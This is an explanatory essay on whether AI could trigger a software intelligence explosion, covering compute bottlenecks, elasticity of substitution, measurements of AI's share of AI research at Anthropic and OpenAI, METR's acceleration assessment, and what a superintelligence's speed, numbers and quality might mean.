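To estimate the possible gains from software, the note compares AI training with human learning. It estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many. Matching the brain would therefore improve efficiency by five orders of magnitude. Software could also surpass the brain, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. For this further gain, the note uses the estimate in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence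 explosion be?* that it could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12, although the summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives 13.

This result depends heavily on the assumed 10²⁹ operations. If a training run of 10²⁷ operations were enough to match top experts, the AI would start only a thousand times less efficient than a person, and the midpoint would fall from 12 to 10. The comparison also assumes that one operation in a neural network is as useful as one in a brain, which is little more than a convenient guess. Still, even a much smaller figure would leave a lot of room for improvement. If capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has so far, three orders of magnitude would bring roughly the same improvement as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier language models.

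The estimate for chip technology comes from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. This allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If a simple arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a perfect conventional chip could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³, which leaves a gap of about six and a half orders of magnitude. The present kind of chip seems able to improve only about 200-fold, or roughly two orders of magnitude. The rest would need technologies that do not exist yet. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go beyond the limit.

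For chip production, the note bases its estimate on how much energy AI could use. It estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025. That share might grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth might increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would be a 300,000-fold increase, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's energy would add another nine orders of magnitude.

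These are estimates of what physics allows, so they are little help in predicting the next decade. A 3,000-fold increase in the energy supply would mean capturing a large part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The estimates still show that if AI progress stops soon after the human level, physical limits on computing are unlikely to be the reason.

### The objection that research needs experiments

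Much of the debate concerns whether the software loop can run on a fixed stock of chips, because only that loop could transform AI within months. Sceptics point out that machine learning is an experimental science. Researchers usually cannot tell whether a new training method will work without testing it, which takes compute. A company with unlimited AI researchers would soon have a long queue of well-designed experiments waiting for chips. As the easy discoveries ran out, each further advance would need more experiments, and progress would slow.

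The strength of this objection depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output, however plentiful the other becomes. A standard formula for the total research effort F, with compute K and labour L given equal weight, is

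F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function, which here is the square root of K times L.

Suppose AI increases research labour 1,000-fold while compute stays the same. In the Cobb-Douglas case, research effort rises by the square root of 1,000, or about 32-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort only doubles. Similarly, if a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, instant thinking would only double its speed.

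| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The effect of a small difference in elasticity grows as labour increases. With ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 gives 2.8 times the research effort and an elasticity of 1 gives 3.2 times. With a million times the labour, an elasticity of 1 gives more than 40 times as much research effort as an elasticity of 0.83.

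Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion. It had no estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it cited economists' estimate of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates that with this elasticity and equal weights on the two inputs, software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now, even with an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers. Other economic estimates give ceilings between 2 and about 100 times the current pace.

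### Attempts to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined this formula with the model in which λ stands for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, software progress on fixed chips accelerates whenever λ is larger than β, as in the simpler models. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the threshold is higher, because λ multiplied by the weight of labour in research must be larger than β. If it is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if β is negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

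Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should respond by using far more compute per employee. They compared compute per employee with the ratio of pay to the price of compute across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and found an elasticity of 2.58. This would mean that labour and compute can easily replace each other, and that a shortage of chips need not stop the software loop.

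But leading models also grew enormously during this period, so an experiment close to their size needed ever more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of such experiments a company can run. These experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that researchers' time could not replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace large experiments at all.

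The data cannot show which version is right, partly because companies do not publish how much compute they spend on research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and every year, which assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate is not robust either. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold.

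In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of what leading companies spend on research, and staff for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a different quantity, the share of compute that goes to experiments, and say only that it is often large. If compute has a weight of two thirds instead of one half, 1,000 times as much labour raises research effort only tenfold, even in the Cobb-Douglas case. Ho and Whitfill conclude that fixed compute would cut the return to research to a third of its usual value. Their central estimates for language models, image recognition and game-playing systems would then all fall below 1, and progress would slow.

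They do not consider this answer final, because both the data and the models are poor. For example, the usual equation implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, although no experiment would have finished by then. Ho and Whitfill would rather have companies or institutes run experiments on research itself. A company could vary researchers' compute budgets at random, much as Cunningham and colleagues propose. It could also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. But checking a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which very few organisations can afford.

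### How AI researchers might manage with less compute

Davidson thinks estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it many thousandfold. Most also measure what happens within a few years, before firms have reorganised to make use of extra workers. And better software, unlike extra workers in a factory, can relieve the shortage of the other input, which here is compute. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at that capability. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the elasticity, so progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β.

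A sceptic can reply that researchers learn most from experiments near the size of the largest models. Better algorithms do not allow more of these experiments if the company uses the savings to train larger models. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments has already fallen, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. Algorithmic progress did not slow down during that period. This is good evidence that a shortage of these experiments does not stop progress by itself. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute and the number of researchers were both growing rapidly then.

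Researchers can also learn from smaller experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If AI researchers could extrapolate that well in general, each experiment would need only a thousandth as much compute. But predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is probably easier than predicting whether a new idea will work at that size.

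Better researchers would also waste less compute. They could find bugs before running experiments, choose the most informative experiments, and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. Under the manufacturing estimate, even an unlimited number of researchers of any ability could speed up progress by only about that much. The survey collected only eight guesses, but it illustrates why studies of adding more workers may not apply to AI systems that are also getting smarter.

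Some improvements hardly need large experiments. Engineers can write better prompts, give a model new tools, or fine-tune it briefly, and sometimes test the result within a day. Epoch AI estimated that a selection of such techniques improved performance by as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would have. AI could quickly find many more such techniques, though they may run out if the underlying model stays the same.

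Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. One of his main reasons is that a lower value would put too low a ceiling on the speed of progress. After discussing with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour, he considers a ceiling below ten times the current speed implausible. This is a judgement about work nobody has tried, and he accepts that a sceptic could reasonably believe in a low ceiling. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, despite the shortage of chips.

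### Retraining time and the need for scale

Even a company with plenty of compute for experiments has to wait for its models to train. If each run takes three months, the company can produce only four new generations a year, however many researchers it has. Progress could still be very fast if each generation were a large improvement. Four generations, each with ten times the effective compute of the last, would bring a 10,000-fold increase in a year.

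Training runs might also get shorter. Forethought gives the example of a two-month run and a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency. A company could use a factor of three to finish in 20 days and still train a model with ten times the effective compute of the last one. In a fast-moving race, companies would have good reason to do this, since a model that took months to train might be outdated by the time it was finished. Forethought concludes that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. However, efficiency gains used to save time can't also be used to increase capability, so shorter runs help only as long as large efficiency gains continue.

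Another difficulty is that some algorithms show their benefits only at large scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Growing compute may also have kept easy discoveries available, because larger models let researchers try ideas that had been useless at smaller sizes. Forethought concedes that a fixed stock of chips would end this, and that the difficulty of finding new ideas might then rise much faster than it has so far.

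There is also evidence of large gains at a fixed, small scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. That is about 2.5-fold a year, well above the 1.5-fold that another study found for small models. Some methods evidently help at sizes that now take little computing power to test. But researchers may have discovered them through much larger experiments, so the figure does not show that they could have made the same progress on the chips of 2019.

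### Limits on chips, memory and electricity

If the stock of chips kept growing quickly, an intelligence explosion would not have to rely on the software loop alone. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. That is about ten doublings in a little over four years, or roughly one every five months.

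Much of this growth was possible because a large industry already existed. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. These chips are also good at training neural networks, and manufacturers could quickly adapt the designs and switch production from other chips. Once AI uses most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity, further growth has to come from better chips or new factories. The chips also need fast memory to supply them with data and a data centre to house and power them, so a shortage of either can leave a company with processors it cannot use.

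The supply of electricity would soon make the recent pace of compute growth impossible. If AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025, a 1,000-fold increase in compute at the same energy efficiency would take one to three times the world's electricity. More efficient chips would reduce this, but the 200-fold improvement that Epoch AI thinks possible with current technology will not arrive all at once. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit compute. Such a limit would also slow software progress if better algorithms kept depending on growing compute, as they have so far.

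### Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil is one of the best-known sceptics of a fast takeoff. He and Tamay Besiroglu ran Epoch AI before they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated the returns to research in several kinds of software. By Whitfill and Wu's summary, the returns could be high enough for a software intelligence explosion if labour can easily replace compute, but the evidence is mixed. In April 2025, Patel's podcast interview with Erdil and Besiroglu opened with a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that can do whatever people can do.

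Erdil now expects faster progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

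The two men agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge, and that society needs a plan in either case. Much more hardware could be available by 2040 than by 2029, because companies would have time to build several generations of chip factories and the power plants to supply them. Since a factory takes years to build, an explosion before 2029 would have to run mostly on chips from factories that already exist or are under construction.

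## Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research

AI already does part of the work of making AI. In June 2026, Favaro and Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much this speeds up development, and that the evidence must come from inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released a good deal of such evidence.

Headline figures on AI's contribution to AI research concern four different effects, though headlines often treat them as one. AI may lead a company to produce more code. It may make research faster, so that the company settles more questions about how to build AI each month. It may make capability grow faster. Finally, the acceleration may be self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Each of these can happen without the next. Engineers can write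 ten times as much code without speeding up research if the code is for tools that nobody needs. Researchers can settle twice as many questions without making capability grow faster if those questions matter half as much. Capability can also grow twice as fast for years without its growth rate rising any further.

### More code

Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. The figure was 80 percent in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These percentages measure Claude's share of the code, so they could rise to 100 without any gain in speed if engineers spent all the time they saved on checking Claude's work. The Decoder reported in the summer that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

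The filing also reported that in the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used an earlier figure of this kind to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, and some colleagues disagreed with his estimate. A limiting case from their discussion shows why such estimates are difficult. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. If writing code then takes no time at all, they can do twice as much of the other work, so their code output can only double. A 45-fold increase is far beyond that limit, so either AI has also sped up the other work enormously, or engineers now produce much more code for each decision they make. The second explanation seems likelier, since writing code now takes so little effort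 that it is worth trying ideas nobody would have bothered with before.

Evidence from the wider software industry also suggests that much of the extra code has little effect. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a matching rise in downloads. The extra code is not necessarily bad. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm did not have to reverse a larger share of them.

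Unlike a typical software firm, an AI company can turn extra code directly into experiments without waiting for customer demand. But those experiments need chips, and someone has to choose them well. The feedback loop depends on how much research effort grows when AI improves, and measuring the amount of code could overstate that growth many times over.

### Faster research

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. If Claude did this 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead. It could also be smaller, because some of the work Claude leads may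 be work that people would not otherwise have done. For example, if a team completes its usual 100 tasks a month and Claude completes another 35 that were never worth a person's time, Claude leads 26 percent of the work, but the team's original projects are no further along.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, reports how often the company's coding agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. The agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. Success varied greatly by type of work, according to OpenAI and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

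| Type of work | Share completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose the agents had not improved and always completed 70 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. Their average would still rise from 23 to 46 percent if easy tasks went from 22 to 60 percent of the total. But researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they come to trust them more, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

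Researchers also use agents far more than before. By October, agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. These figures measure effort and don't show what it achieved. People still supplied nearly all the main ideas. Researchers credited humans with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers who work on initial training said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

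Choosing what to try next is perhaps the hardest part of research to automate. The Next Web reports that Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

### How much faster researchers think they are

Both companies have asked their staff how much AI helps, with very different results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual does not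 make the whole company equally faster. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had also criticised the sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people is as good as a full team without agents, agents make the team about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is also based only on opinions, here about a hypothetical trade, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues, but it is far below 12. It is probably the better of the two estimates because staff had to compare agents with something whose value they knew.

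### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, the result was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR then built harder tasks. On 20 November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. In June, The Next Web had reported a doubling time of roughly four months, compared with seven months for the earlier trend.

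METR's tasks are mostly in software. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. These results are strong evidence that AI can do more of the work in the feedback loop, but test tasks have clear instructions and a definite end. OpenAI's agents complete close to half of the real assignments that take a person two to four hours. This corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's highest figure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening, based on internal data from OpenAI and Google.

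The comparison is rough, partly because OpenAI's figure averages over whatever models and tasks its researchers used. Reliability also matters. *AI 2027* and similar forecasts often use an 80 percent success rate. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that the best public models could meet that standard on tasks that take people a little over an hour, when at a 50 percent success rate they were already near the limit of what METR's old tests could measure. An agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if a computer can check the result, but if a person has to check it, the checking can take up most of the time saved.

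### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of faster growth in capability comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data that thezvi lists in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* include benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, and records of changes in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

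METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted one trend to models from before October 2025 and another to later ones, including three that Anthropic had not released. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 without the newest models. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

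METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 percent of the present acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's extra help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode on the assessment, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it has lasted. The timing also fits AI as the cause, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

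Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. It also acknowledges that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret the data. The redactions could hide weaknesses in the argument, but METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously.

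METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report, which said progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2; the private data gave 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

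### Other explanations for the doubled pace

A single large jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's score normally rises 15 points a year, but one year an unusually large model adds another 8. The score rises 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the normal amount, even though research was no faster before or after the jump. Ord raised this objection about Claude Mythos, which came from a much bigger training run than earlier models. Allowing for the jump, he estimated that the trend was only 1.4 times as steep.

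A jump alone does not fit the data well, because the later unreleased models kept improving quickly. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. The jump may also have come from human research. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". This is compatible with METR's view that AI mattered less in late 2025 than it does now, but it means that part of the year's progress is not evidence about the feedback loop.

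Anthropic may also have been catching up, getting the same boost that OpenAI got a year earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning, some company should be progressing about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company sped up only once.

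METR's comparison with other developers gives this idea some support. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been unusually low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A new training method would explain a single change of pace but not a pace that kept rising, so the next year of data should help to distinguish between the two explanations.

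The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. In an analysis of public models, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration may not extend to other fields. Benchmark scores can also understate progress. Improvement in Claude's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve some of the most famous open problems in the field.

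### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, accounting for 60 to 80 percent of it according to a guess in *My picture of the present in AI*. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.25 to 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to double. Labour is also only one input to better algorithms. In the Cobb-Douglas case, with labour and compute weighted equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Using a range of 2 to 3 for the speedup in algorithmic progress, Cotra concludes that AI must have multiplied labour by 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, so the required labour multiplier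 may now be about 10.

Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls. But weak polls and a simple model can agree by chance, and OpenAI's figures also fit the model with a much smaller gain. If agents make labour 1.7 times as productive, the same calculation gives overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is also about 1.2 times the 14 points a year in Epoch's own estimate since late 2024. The match is far from proof, since the two periods overlap and most of the growth in agent use came after May. But the figures do show that a company's agents can do 11 times as much work while its models improve only slightly faster than before.

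### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the feedback loop may still be too weak to make progress accelerate by itself. A loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles every gain from outside effort, so it would double the long-run pace as long as staff and chips kept growing at their old rates.

This example assumes that the pace has settled. If it is still rising, the loop could be stronger. METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months. It also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

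A self-sustaining acceleration would appear as a curve that keeps getting steeper after researchers adjust for growth in staff and chips. METR's public chart shows two straight lines with different slopes, and one year of scores from a few models is too little to show whether the second line is bending upwards. In interviews, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists human researchers for now, with some signs that it will soon contribute more by itself, which is a reason to expect a stronger feedback loop later.

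### Data that could settle the question

Companies already hold most of the information that researchers would need, though some of it would require new experiments:

- The training dates, compute and benchmark scores of all large models, including unreleased ones, would help to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a jump caused by one big training run. Companies should report compute for initial training and reinforcement learning separately, because a shift between them could explain a change like the one nostalgebraist describes.
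- Research staff numbers and compute for experiments, month by month, would show how much of the progress came from growth in outside inputs. The share of research compute that goes to running AI agents would help to estimate the strength of the loop.
- Success rates on a fixed set of real research tasks, which the company repeats with each new model, would remove the uncertainty about what researchers choose to delegate.
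- The random trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose would measure AI's effect directly, provided that companies judge the resulting algorithms instead of counting code.
- The time between a model's first internal use and that of its successor would show whether generations are getting shorter.
- The exact wording of staff surveys, and how long people spent answering, would make the results easier to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic for these details and for a precise definition of the speed-up it believes in.

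OpenAI supports a legal requirement for AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended withholding some data, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious objection to publishing the algorithms behind a gain, but a much weaker one to publishing headcounts, survey questions and the dates of training runs, because a rival would learn little from them about how to build a better model.

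## The capability of a superintelligence and how it is misjudged

Even perfect measurements of how fast AI is improving would not show what a superintelligence could do. People who discuss this accuse one another of expecting too little, by imagining a very clever person or a chatbot that makes fewer errors, or too much, by imagining a mind that knows everything and can talk anyone into anything. The same person can make both mistakes at once.

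### Faster, more numerous and better minds

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the book's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however long they try. The guide compares the three forms to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Someone who pictures a superintelligence as a single clever person is considering only quality, and only a small improvement in it.

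The effect of speed is easy to calculate.

| Speed relative to a person | Time for one subjective year | How long a 72-hour wait would seem |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 days | 3 months |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 82 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 8,200 years |

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's illustrations of what faster thinking would allow. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulated brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of thinking in a working day. Bostrom also says the 10,000-fold mind would watch a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours. This slightly exaggerates the time, since a cup falls a metre in under half a second, which would seem like about 75 minutes to such a mind.

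The last column of the table shows what such calculations leave out. Some laboratories that make custom proteins deliver within 72 hours, and thinking faster does not shorten that wait. The million-fold figure is also doubtful. Bostrom points out that electronic components are about ten million times as fast as neurons, but a machine may need many more steps than a brain to complete a thought. Today's language models produce text about a hundred times as fast as a person thinks. Yudkowsky accepted that the first advanced AI might be slow even if it ran on a large share of the world's computing power, though he thought such an AI would have the most to gain from better algorithms.

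Copying multiplies the effect of speed. Suppose a company replaces each of 1,000 researchers with 30 equally good AIs that work at 30 times human speed, as in Davidson and Houlden's definition of automated research. It then has the equivalent of 900,000 researchers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that existing data centres could supply the equivalent of millions of engineers if AI models could do the work of a mid-level engineer, whereas probably fewer than 10,000 people now do research on the most advanced AI.

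The company's research would speed up by less than 900 times, because the AIs would share the same chips and partly repeat one another's work. If labour and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, 900 times the labour gives 30 times the research effort. If doubling the effort then brings only 41 percent more progress, progress would be about 5.5 times as fast. However, counting the AIs as 900,000 people understates their labour, because people sleep and take weekends off. AIs that never stopped would do the work of 3.8 million researchers on a 40-hour week.

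Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI that can substitute for human researchers will bring a century of technological progress within a decade. This tenfold speed-up is far more modest than the raw multiplication suggests.

Large numbers also help less when a task is hard to divide. In 1999, more than 50,000 people took part in an online chess game against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky recounts that the team played far better than its strongest members could have individually, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves and four months. The game is a good reason not to treat a group's ability as the sum of its members' abilities. It is weaker evidence about copies of an AI, which might share their whole analysis and would not need to choose moves by majority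 vote.

Nobody can do a similar calculation for quality, because it isn't clear what it would mean to make a mind ten times better. Bostrom relies instead on comparisons with other animals and with people who lack a particular mental ability. A chimpanzee that thought a million times faster would probably still never understand algebra. He also argues that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but could all eventually achieve the same things, since a fast enough mind or a large enough group of minds could work out how to build better ones.

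Some people doubt that any mind could be better than a human one in this sense. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, it is a theorem that a mind at the human level can already think about anything thinkable, so future minds can be faster but not deeper. This sounds plausible because, with enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can. Yudkowsky replies that someone who could never grasp linear algebra could still, given endless time and paper, simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. That person still would not understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would.

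### Einstein, the "village idiot" and the chimpanzee

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* gives the best-known argument that people expect too little of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky argues that the range from the "village idiot" to Einstein is a tiny part of the scale of intelligence, and that we take it for most of the scale because it covers the minds we meet in everyday life. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain structures, perhaps with minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain is much further from both. When he showed this scale at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

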